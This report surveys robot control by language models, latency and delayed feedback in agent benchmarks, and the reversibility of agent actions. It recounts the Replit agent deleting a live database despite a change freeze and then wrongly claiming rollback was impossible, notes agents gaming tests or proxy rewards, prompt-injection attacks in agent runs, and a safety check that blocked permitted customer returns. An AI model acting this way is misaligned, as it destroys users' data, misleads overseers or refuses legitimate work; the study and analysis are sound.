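Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic attribute their models' gains in Project Fetch to general improvement, and state that the gains did not come from a concerted effort to improve robotics. If skill with text and code transfers to controlling robots, each new model should be better at it even without training for it. Otherwise, the obvious explanation for the recent gains is that laboratories have started training their models to control robots.

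Playground's data support both ideas, for different models. Across 21 language models, those with higher coding scores generally had higher robot ratings, as expected if models control robots largely by writing code. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the newest top models did much better than their coding scores predicted. Playground fitted a trend to 13 models released before October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above it and GPT-6.2 Astra 382 points. Under the rating formula, those gaps multiply the odds of outscoring a rival by about 3 and 9.

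A larger gain in coding did not always come with a larger gain in robot rating. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 317 points above GPT-6 Astra's, although its average coding percentile was only 7 points higher, at 86. Gemini 4 Carbon beat Gemini 4 Argon by 20 percentile points in coding, with 84 against 64, but by only 70 points in robot rating. Controlling for a measure of general intelligence hardly changed the results for the leaders.

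Playground believes that laboratories are now fine-tuning models for robots, but concedes that public results don't establish the cause. Thirteen models are a small sample for estimating a trend, and better harnesses for the latest models could also raise their ratings. The laboratories may also have trained the models for related tasks. Williams notes that OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra for using computers and making 3D models. Training a model to click the right button or design a car transmission requires improving its sense of space, which would probably also help it position a gripper.

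PEAR shows that training for robots can produce the pattern Playground found. The MIT team took Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, without demonstrations or data from real robots. Before this training, the model failed all 30 tests on a real two-armed robot. Afterwards it passed 18, according to 机器之心. Its scores on nine general tests, including mathematics and coding, hardly changed. A laboratory could therefore train a much larger model the same way without affecting the coding scores that Playground used for its predictions.

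That doesn't establish that OpenAI or Anthropic did so, but it makes general skill alone a poor explanation for the latest jump. The simplest explanation is that text and code gave models enough knowledge to set up a robot and plan a task, and that some extra training on robots, simulators or 3D software improved their control of movement. PEAR also began with a model that had general knowledge, so its gains may depend on both that knowledge and the extra training.

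Researchers disagree about how far this will go. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton expects smaller local models to remain necessary because Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on a robot that might lose its internet connection. Better coding or more robot training wouldn't fully solve these problems of speed and size.

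The explanation matters for predicting which machines a model will be able to operate. Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that if general models can control robots competently, any robot with an internet connection could become far more capable through a software update, with no new sensors or motors. Such a model could spread across many kinds of machine much faster than one that engineers had to adapt to each body. If skill depends on training with particular robots, the spread would be slower and easier for a laboratory to foresee. A fair test would use an unfamiliar body and a task with no close equivalent in public benchmarks. Berman and colleagues tried something like this with TwinFlipper, a new pinball-like game in which models had to keep a ball in the air. All the models did poorly when they controlled the flippers directly, but those tests predate the models that now lead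 Playground's index.

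## How delay between action and result changes what a model can do

If a robot arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second and the model controlling it takes 2 seconds to choose a command, the arm will have moved a metre from its position in the camera image the model used. Because of this latency, a command that suited the old position may be wrong for the new one. Outcome delay, the wait to find out whether an action was right, causes trouble later, when someone trying to improve the model can't tell which of its actions mattered.

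### Tests that wait for the model

Most tests of language models don't show the effects of latency, because the environment stops while the model decides. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes this about tests that use websites, text games, customer support and code. Business simulations often work the same way. According to *ARE* (2025), the original Vending-Bench moves its clock only when the agent acts, and delivers all new events together each simulated morning. *Gaia2* (2026) is an exception, because its clock keeps running while the model generates text.

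*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games that move forward at a fixed rate. If the model hasn't answered in time, the game applies a default action, such as continuing in the same direction. The researchers measured time in generated tokens, so the results don't depend on the hardware. When the game moved once every 32,000 tokens, a model that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1. When it moved every 4,000 tokens, the same model scored 0.05. In one game of Snake, the model made a sensible plan, but the snake moved while it was reasoning, so following the plan led the snake into a wall. A model that answered quickly kept up, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

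Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared newer models on six video games. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model designed to choose quickly from a list of options, took about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev 13.51. Speed alone wasn't enough, since the fastest model answered in a quarter of a second but scored 7.42, while the best took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62. All the models received text descriptions of the games, so the test leaves out the time needed to interpret images.

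Even a short delay can be fatal in a game that moves in steps. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model observed the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to respond, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it had moved down a row by the time it turned, and it hit a hazard.

### Keeping track of pending actions

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to handle a fixed delay. If every action takes effect $d$ steps after the agent chooses it, the current state $s_t$ isn't enough for a good choice, because $d$ earlier actions are still on their way. The solution is to include those actions in the state:

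$$x_t=(s_t,a_{t-d},\dots,a_{t-1})$$

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this larger state contains everything the agent can know at that moment, so the problem can be treated as an ordinary one without delay. However, the number of states grows quickly with the delay. With 4 possible actions and a delay of 3 steps, there are $4^3=64$ possible queues of pending actions, so there can be up to 64 times as many states. With a delay of 10 steps, there can be over a million times as many. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, prove that a standard planning method can need a number of rounds proportional to this larger number of states.

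A language model doesn't store a separate entry for each state, so its harness can list the pending commands in the prompt using a few extra tokens. The model still has to predict the state of the world when its new command takes effect, which is harder in some environments than in others.

Derman and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has two states. At each step it switches to the other state with probability $p$, whatever the agent does. The agent earns a point if its action matches the state when the action takes effect. If $p$ is at least one half, the agent's best guess is right with probability

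$$\frac{1+(2p-1)^d}{2}$$

If the environment always switches, the agent is always right, however long the delay. If the environment switches with probability $p = 0.9$ at each step, the agent is right 90% of the time with a delay of one step, 76% with three steps and 55% with ten. A long delay therefore matters much less when the agent is predicting the movement of a robot arm on a planned path than when it is predicting the movement of a person's hand reaching across the table.

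Derman and colleagues wrote an algorithm that predicts the future state and chooses an action for it, without enlarging the state. It beat two standard alternatives in 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps.

Real delays also vary from one action to the next. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) describes one fix, holding every action until the longest expected delay has passed. This makes the delay predictable but makes every action as late as the slowest one.

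### Planning the next movement while moving

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually produce a sequence of several actions per call, called an action chunk. The robot then doesn't have to wait for the model before every small movement, but it carries out the chunk without using any new images. In the simplest arrangement, the robot also stops while the model computes the next chunk.

In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) calculate the longest time such a robot can take to react to a change. Let $L$ be the time for one model call and $D$ the time to carry out a chunk. If something changes just after the camera takes an image, the model has to finish the current call, the robot has to carry out the whole chunk, and the model has to make another call, which takes $D+2L$ in total. If the model computes each chunk while the robot is still moving, the longest reaction time is $2L$. On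 a fast data-centre chip, with $D$ at 500 milliseconds and $L$ at about 23, this shortens the longest reaction time from about 546 milliseconds to 46.

The new chunk is out of date when it starts, because the robot has moved during the call. VLASH corrects for this by adding the queued movements to the robot's current position and giving the model the result, which is where the new chunk will begin. Tang and colleagues also had to change the training, because VLAs tended to ignore the stated position and rely on the image. They paired each image with several later positions and the right movements for each, so the model could succeed only by using the position.

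A robot using VLASH returned 11 of 20 serves in ping-pong. It returned none when it stopped to compute, when it computed while moving without correcting for the delay, or when it used an earlier, slower correction. VLASH predicts only the robot's path, not the ball's, but faster reactions leave less of the ball's path to predict. The researchers also merged consecutive small movements into larger ones, which let the robot finish ordinary tasks 1.5 to 2 times as fast with little loss of accuracy.

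### Where a robot's computing time goes

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 VLAs on two computers small enough to go on a robot. On one, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. The researchers divided each call into seven stages, including preparing the images, encoding them and generating the actions. Generating the actions took longest in 14 of the 19 configurations.

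A model's size explained only 9% of the variation in latency on the Jetson. The number of times the model repeats its generation step matters much more. If it repeats the step $N$ times and each repetition takes time $t$, then

$$T_{\text{generation}}\approx N\,t$$

VLA-0 writes its actions as text, one token at a time. Each call generates 208 tokens, which takes 99% of the call's time. GR00T N1.7 is nearly as large, but it is 53 times as fast because it refines a whole chunk of actions in a few steps. Two models that reason in words before they act use about 91% of each call's time for the reasoning.

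Xu and colleagues count a model as keeping up if it produces at least 20 actions per second, the rate at which a common robot simulator carries them out. Ten of the 19 configurations reached that rate on the Jetson. A model that keeps up can still react slowly, though. The released version of π0.5 produces 50 actions per call, so at 20 actions per second the robot acts on a new image only every 2.5 seconds.

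Better software cut π0.5's time per call from 318 milliseconds to 44, and GR00T's from 119 to 46. The most effective software works for only these two of the 18 models, and only on the Jetson. With the faster software, preparing images on the CPU took 39% of GR00T's call time, up from 12%, so a faster GPU would help less than before.

### Fast control under slow planning

Another solution is to give quick decisions to one system and slow ones to another. In Berman and colleagues' walking tests, separate software moved the robot's legs, so the language model could take several seconds to decide without the robot falling over. This division works less well when the slow system has to make the quick decisions, as when Claude couldn't steer the rolling ball in Project Fetch.

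Wen and colleagues ran two models in parallel. One reasoned about a long plan while the other acted at every step and could read the unfinished reasoning. At the highest speed, the pair scored 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the planner alone.

Pan and colleagues used the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, only between games. It analyzed Jev's failures, tried alternatives from saved points, and wrote short rules, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. A new set of rules replaced the old one only if it raised Jev's score on separate tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19. The rules also helped three other models. But the method depends on returning to a saved point, which a real robot or shop can't do.

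A developer with only one model has to choose its size. A larger model may find a better trade, but too late to make it before someone else does. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) studied this choice in simulated high-frequency trading and a fighting game, and found that the best model balanced speed and quality.

### Which decision earned the result

Suppose a model running a shop changes suppliers on Monday, rewrites a product page on Tuesday and lowers prices on Wednesday. Profit rises over the next three months. Working out how much each decision contributed is called credit assignment.

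A long delay causes little trouble if each result can be traced to one action, because a training program can store the action and pair it with the result when it arrives. An online shop can often trace a sale to a particular advertisement this way, but its profit combines the effects of many decisions. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a business. Each night, it turns the previous day's demand into orders, cancels shipments that missed their two-day deadline, releases payments from escrow, delivers stock and updates the shop's reputation. The balance the next morning therefore reflects decisions from several days.

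Discounting weakens the signal from distant results. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 10 steps after an action counts for 90% of its value, one 100 steps later for 37%, and one 1,000 steps later for 0.004%, which is too little to have much effect on training. Raising the factor to 0.999 increases the last figure to 37%, but the total reward credited to the action then also includes much more of what the model's next thousand decisions caused.

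Decisions made between an action and its result add noise. Suppose switching to a better supplier adds $10 to a business's profit once, and everything else makes each day's profit vary independently with a standard deviation of $20. If the $10 shows up the same day, the owner has to detect it against $20 of noise. If the owner sees only the total after 90 days, the noise is $20\times\sqrt{90}\approx190$ dollars. Even if the owner already knows the average profit with the old supplier, estimating the gain with a standard error of $5 takes $(20/5)^2=16$ one-day trials, but about 1,440 ninety-day trials. Running the longer trials one after another would take 355 years.

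A simulator can run those trials in parallel and deliver some results early. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six firms trade coffee for 90 simulated days, and each agent sees its overnight sales the next morning. But early results have to be accurate. The model managing the shop in *KiranaBench* (2026) learns what happened only through its staff, so a wrong report can go uncorrected. One early mistake can also cause many later losses, as when customers keep leaving because nobody is at the counter.

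### Proxies for slow results

Developers often shorten the wait by training on a proxy instead of the slower result. A shop that uses daily sales rather than quarterly profit gets about 90 results per quarter instead of one. More results reduce random error, but they can't remove a consistent difference between the proxy and the goal.

Suppose a Friday discount raises that day's sales by 20% because regular customers buy what they would have bought on Monday at full price. A model rewarded for each day's sales learns to offer more discounts, and quarterly profit falls. The model can learn this from its score alone, without looking for a loophole as some of the coding agents that gamed their tests did.

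The owner can occasionally check the proxy against quarterly profit, but each check also takes a quarter. The longer the outcome is delayed, the more decisions a model can make using a bad proxy before anyone notices.

### From milliseconds to months

The connections in the table differ enormously in how often the model acts and how long it waits for a useful result.

| Connection | Typical pace | Wait for a useful result | Source |
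|---|---|---|---|
| Robot control | One movement every 20 to 50 milliseconds | The next sensor reading | Tang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| Running video game | One decision every 0.25 to 19 seconds | Under a second for some collisions | Pan and colleagues |
| Code editor | Program output often within seconds | Up to an hour for a user's reaction | Jackson and colleagues |
| Trading account | One prompt every two or three minutes | About four years to tell skill from luck, at a Sharpe ratio of 1 | Nof1 for the pace |
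| Simulated coffee firm | One command every 30 simulated minutes | Overnight for sales, 90 days for the final result | *CoffeeBench* |

Ninety days is almost 400 million times as long as 20 milliseconds. Acting more often doesn't always bring clear results sooner. A trading model acts far more often than the coffee firm but waits much longer for clear evidence of skill. Faster hardware would help the robot most, while the trader and the coffee firm mainly need better ways to learn from slow results.

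### Whether models can tell the time

A language model working to a deadline has to track elapsed time, but it has no internal clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model receives tokens but no direct measure of elapsed time, and that counting tokens is unreliable because some providers run the same model at different speeds. An agent can check a clock through its harness, but it has to initiate the check and then use the result.

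*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks, asking them to work for set periods from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for a task was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable 1.9 times as long. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. Swapping the harnesses changed little, so the difference came mainly from the models.

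Some agents filled the requested time by waiting. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent slept after it had apparently finished in 14 runs and rechecked earlier work in 74. When asked to spend 75 seconds on an exam question, Fable found its answer after about 20 and then checked the clock repeatedly until the time ran out. The longest request produced a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks. Fable's habit of stopping early therefore often did not lower its score, although it would be a problem for a user who wanted it to keep improving the work for an hour.

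The agents also depended on written clues to estimate how long they had worked. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when its record of the task included timestamps and other time cues, and by a factor of 5.38 when it did not.

A harness can supply a model with information about time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated under limits of four to six minutes. They did better when every message stated the time left than when they knew only the total. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), four of the models checked a clock after a long pause in a conversation in 93.5% of cases when the user's message had no date, and in 17.9% when it had one.

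An agent can know the time and still use old information. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether agents fetch information again when enough time has passed for it to change. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report that agents in that test kept making mistakes even when they were given timestamps.

### Waiting for events and people

An agent that needs an answer from a person may have to wait for hours. If the answer takes eight hours and the agent checks every five minutes, it makes 96 model calls, each with the whole history in the prompt. *The Agent Board* (2026) proposes that the agent post its request and stop, and that the harness restart it when the answer arrives. This takes two model calls no matter how long the wait is. If the wait is only a few seconds, keeping a single tool call open is even more efficient.

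An agent that waits for an event doesn't necessarily respond more slowly than one that sleeps for a set time. *SentinelBench* (2026) compared a tool for each method and found the event tool substantially cheaper. GPT-5.4 took an average of 81 seconds to react with the event tool and 73 with the sleep tool, but two other models reacted faster with the event tool.

Recognising when to wait is harder for agents than recognising when to act. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs in simulated workplaces where every turn took 30 simulated seconds, whichever model was running, so a missed deadline showed poor judgement rather than slow computing. In one task, the agent scheduled television programmes and needed a sales manager's written approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. GPT-6.2 Astra waited for approval in one of three runs and made the offer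 too early in the other two. Across the benchmark, more reasoning reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

### Correcting an agent while it works

Most agents accept a request, work alone and report at the end. A user who notices a mistake halfway through has to either let the agent finish or stop it and start again. Zhai and colleagues tested a third option, which they call streaming execution. The user can send a correction at any time, and the harness checks for one after each step.

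Suppose an agent has compared flights, booked a hotel and emailed the address to the guests when the user asks for a hotel nearer the station. The agent looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and that it can't exactly undo, which is the hotel booking. It keeps the flight comparison, cancels the booking, sends the guests a correction and continues from there.

In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this method produced results about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The tasks had only 12 to 15 steps, and the tools were simulated, so the runs did not involve real hotels, which can refuse refunds.

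The person sending the correction also adds a delay. If an agent acts every ten seconds and the user takes five minutes to notice a mistake, the agent has taken 30 more actions. Zhai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can fully satisfy the corrected request if one of those actions conflicts with it and nobody can undo that action or make up for it.

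## Which actions can be undone

An action is reversible if somebody can return everything it changed to its earlier state. Suppose an agent deletes its owner's list of silver bars. If last night's copy is on another disk, the owner can restore it, but the agent can't unless its harness gives it access to that disk. If there is no copy, the owner can weigh the bars and write a new list. If the agent emailed the list to a stranger before deleting it, restoring the file doesn't unsend the email. Reversibility therefore depends on who is trying to undo the action, what was saved beforehand and who has seen the result, as well as on the action itself.

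Zhai and colleagues, who proved that some corrections come too late for any algorithm, conclude that developers can reduce these costs only by changing an agent's tools or postponing its irreversible steps. They describe a task by its reversibility ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{tools that change nothing or can be exactly undone}}{\text{all tools available}}$$

The ratio is easy to inflate. Ten more tools for reading files would raise it without making any deletion easier to undo.

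### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) presents a finer classification and applies it to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act freely | 333 | Reading from a database |
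| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user | 31 | Saving a new version of a project in Git, a version-control program |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 | Clearing Git's list of changes waiting to be saved |
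| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission | 115 | Running a command that changes a database |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if something recorded that state in full, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might meet the first condition but not the other two.

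By these labels, the reversibility ratio of the whole collection is 364/536, or 0.68, but 333 of those 364 tools change nothing. Of the 203 tools that change something, only 15% are restorable and 57% are irreversible. The labels are deliberately cautious, because each tool starts in the class of its worst possible effect. For example, a tool that runs database commands is in R4, even though someone could reverse many of those commands with a record of the old values.

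Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools with the help of an AI system and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, the two ends of the scale, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, Sufi kept just one in that class. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

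The match rate of about half doesn't measure accuracy, since neither set of ratings is known to be right. An AI system helped draft the labels and proposed 139 of the ratings. Sufi, a co-author, approved those ratings in batches, so this was not an independent check. The 20 servers aren't a random sample, and counting tools doesn't measure how often agents use each one. The study is better evidence that people need to state their assumptions about recovery than that 21% of tools are irreversible.

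### Restoring a state without erasing later work

The simplest way to prepare for a mistake is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state before an action. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone else works on the same file between the agent's mistake and the restoration. They used four versions of a short text and three recovery methods.

| What a colleague did after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing else changed | Merge the versions |
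|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Stopped and left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| Edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Stopped and left the file alone | Stopped and left the file alone |

The results were the same for all four texts. Restoring the whole file returned it to its earlier state, as intended, but destroyed legitimate work. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added. In Git, a command meant to remove the agent's latest version instead removed a colleague's newer version from the end of the history and left the agent's in place. These were small local tests in which people's edits came one after another, so they don't show how often this happens in practice or what happens when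 two people write at once.

Restoring a checkpoint, like resetting a container, affects only the systems that the checkpoint copied. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a system that operates ordinary applications through their screens and labels each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. When a user asks to roll back, the system previews which steps it can reverse and marks those it can't. In tests, it restored the earlier state in four of six trials, but six trials are too few for a reliable success rate. Two ordinary agents running the same model restored it in none of their eight trials because they had no restore command. On the full set of tasks, the system took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler of the two agents.

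Systems that can undo their actions are still rare in research. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found that 27 described any way to roll something back. Those 27 include three different operations: correcting the agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished series of steps, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. The last is the rarest, and it also requires a record of which stored information led to which action. If a false entry in an agent's memory caused 12 orders, correcting the entry doesn't show which orders to cancel.

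### Sagas

Database researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A database can normally treat a group of changes as one transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. To guarantee this, it usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, which is impractical if the transaction lasts for hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, $T_1,\dots,T_n$, and giving each a compensating transaction, $C_i$. The system then guarantees that either every step finishes or the completed steps are compensated in reverse order:

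$$T_1,T_2,\dots,T_j,C_j,\dots,C_2,C_1$$

Suppose a flight has 100 reservations. An agent books a seat, and then four other people book, bringing the total to 105. If the agent cancelled by restoring the old figure of 100, it would erase the other four bookings. The compensating transaction instead subtracts one, leaving 104. It undoes the agent's booking rather than restoring the earlier total, so it avoids the mistake made in the whole-file restorations.

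Cancelling a booking can still leave things different from how they would have been if the agent had never booked. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* states that compensation guarantees a consistent state, which may not be the one that would otherwise have existed. For example, if the agent briefly held the last seat on a flight, another traveller might have seen that the flight was full and taken the train before the agent cancelled.

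Garcia-Molina and Salem thought that programmers could compensate even for some actions that are hard to undo, by sending a second letter to explain the first or by asking a bank to stop a cheque. Firing a missile was their example of an action that may have no compensation. They had each step register its compensating transaction as it finished, so that the system could still find it after a crash. Such a record is useful for language models too, because a harness may shorten the history in the prompt before anyone discovers a mistake. If the harness has stored the booking number and the cancellation command, they don't have to stay in the prompt.

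### Looking for the way back first

Sagas repair mistakes afterwards. A harness can also look for a way to undo an action before allowing it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, do this with a hand-written list of which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. When an agent proposes a change, the program searches the list for a sequence of inverse actions, $\pi$, and scores it by its weakest step:

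$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

A step that restores the earlier state scores close to 1. A compensating step scores lower because of what it can't restore, such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible step scores 0. If the list's author is 0.9 confident in a compensating step that loses 10% of the value, the step scores $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. The program refuses any action scoring below 0.80, so it narrowly allows this one.

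Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The check improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of the six models at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop it often did harm. The score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and the check blocked the model 150 times from processing returns, which are hard to reverse but which customers are entitled to request.

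Even the gains at the airline may have little to do with the search. In one variation, the program accepted only exact inverses. The airline's list contained none, so the program refused almost every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A rule that refused every change would probably have done as well. The test also measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and the program never carried out an inverse sequence to see whether it worked.

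### A penalty for closing off the future

A developer could instead train an agent to avoid unnecessary irreversible changes without listing them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, the state that would exist if the agent had behaved differently. Let $R(x;s)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$, from 0 for impossible to 1. The penalty is the average loss of access across all states in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

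$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Suppose a room has eight possible states, defined by which of three vases are intact, and that $R$ is 1 whenever a state is reachable at all. While all three vases are whole, the agent can reach all eight states. Breaking one vase makes the four states in which it is intact unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would be 1 in all three cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the others.

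An agent penalized for irreversible actions will still take them when the reward is large enough. It will break eggs if the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty, but it won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds, because the time saved brings too little reward.

The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the baseline. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the penalty led it to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing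 nothing for just that step, and by counting delayed effects. But doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling it over the seats.

All these tests took place in tiny grid worlds. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is infeasible for a company's database or a kitchen. The formula also treats all states as equally valuable. In a room with a hundred vases, the eleventh broken vase would add less than 0.001 to the penalty, although its owner might value it as much as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people how much weight to give each state. A developer who assigns tools to classes by hand is also judging which states matter, but much more crudely.

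### What an undo is worth

How much a lost option matters depends on the chance that someone will want it back and on what it would then be worth. Suppose deleting an old file saves $10 in storage, but there is a 5% chance that somebody needs it, in which case the loss is $1,000. The expected value of deleting it is

$$10-0.05\times1000=-40$$

dollars, so the agent should leave the file alone. If a $2 check reliably shows whether anyone needs the file, the agent pays for the check every time and deletes the file in the 95% of cases where it is safe:

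$$0.95\times10-2=7.50$$

If the agent can instead delete the file and restore it for $5 when someone asks, it keeps the saving 95% of the time and pays for a restoration the other 5%:

$$0.95\times10-0.05\times5=9.25$$

The undo is worth $1.75 more per file than the check because the agent pays for it only when something goes wrong. If the check already exists, $1.75 is also the most anyone should pay per file to have the undo available.

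This assumes that the undo always works. If it works with probability $q$, and a failed attempt costs nothing extra, the expected value of deleting is $-40+49.25q$ dollars. Deleting beats the check only if the undo works more than about 96% of the time, and beats leaving the file alone only if it works more than about 81% of the time. Delay can easily reduce $q$ below both thresholds. If the backup lasts 30 days and half of the mistakes are discovered after that, $q$ is 0.5 and each deletion loses about $15 on average.

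The check can fail too. If it misses 15% of the files that people need, it is barely better than leaving every file in place. This is a problem for human approval, the usual safeguard for irreversible steps, because an approver who has clicked "yes" to a hundred harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

Waghmare and Sufi's data give some idea of how many requests there would be. For 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they worked out where different rules would have made the agent stop and ask. In some of the runs, attackers had planted instructions in material that the agent read. They could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

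| When the agent must ask | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions stopped, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| By class, with extra caution about sending data out | 1,904 | 29 |

The last rule would have triggered about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, with at least one request in 651 of the 770 ordinary runs that succeeded. It stopped 11 additional attacks, all because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, so an action that looks like reading can also disclose information.

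Saving a copy before private file edits would have removed only one approval request from the ordinary runs, because few actions qualified. Nobody was asked for approval in these runs, so the figures don't show how many attacks people would have caught or how much work they would have lost while waiting.

### Words and data that people have already seen

When a model only writes, its text is easy to delete, but the effect on a reader is hard to undo. When OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it stopped new conversations with the faulty version but couldn't take back encouragement that people had already acted on.

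Researchers disagree about how to classify a message that someone has read. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can write a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Both rules seem to give too little weight to the message's content. A correction fully fixes a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting, and a leaked password becomes useless once its owner changes it. A patient's diagnosis has no such remedy, so an agent's unauthorised access to health data, as in the 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare portal, is harder to put right than most faulty code.

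### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr also reported that the same database was used for development and for real business data.

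The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. It was wrong, and he recovered the data himself, but he could easily have treated the deletion as final if he had believed the agent. An agent's account of what it can undo is a model output like any other, so the harness or the user has to test it.

Replit's documentation at the time, quoted by The Stack, warned that a rollback affected the entire development environment, including the user's own later edits. With the company's current backup system, Replit explains, restoring a backup replaces the current data, and the user needs help from support staff to get that data back. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, restoring a backup to repair a mistake is therefore itself an R3 action.

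Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes after the incident, including better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The most important was separating development databases from live ones, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it misreads or doesn't follow an instruction to leave the data alone.

### Knight Capital and cancelled trades

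A trader can sell what it bought by mistake, but only at whatever price other people will pay. This nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a large American broker, on August 1, 2012. Its trading software was conventional and used no language model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in a 2013 order. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new code activated an old function, which kept sending orders without tracking whether they had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

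Knight's first attempt to undo the error made things worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction like the eighth. After the trading stopped, Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the software ran.

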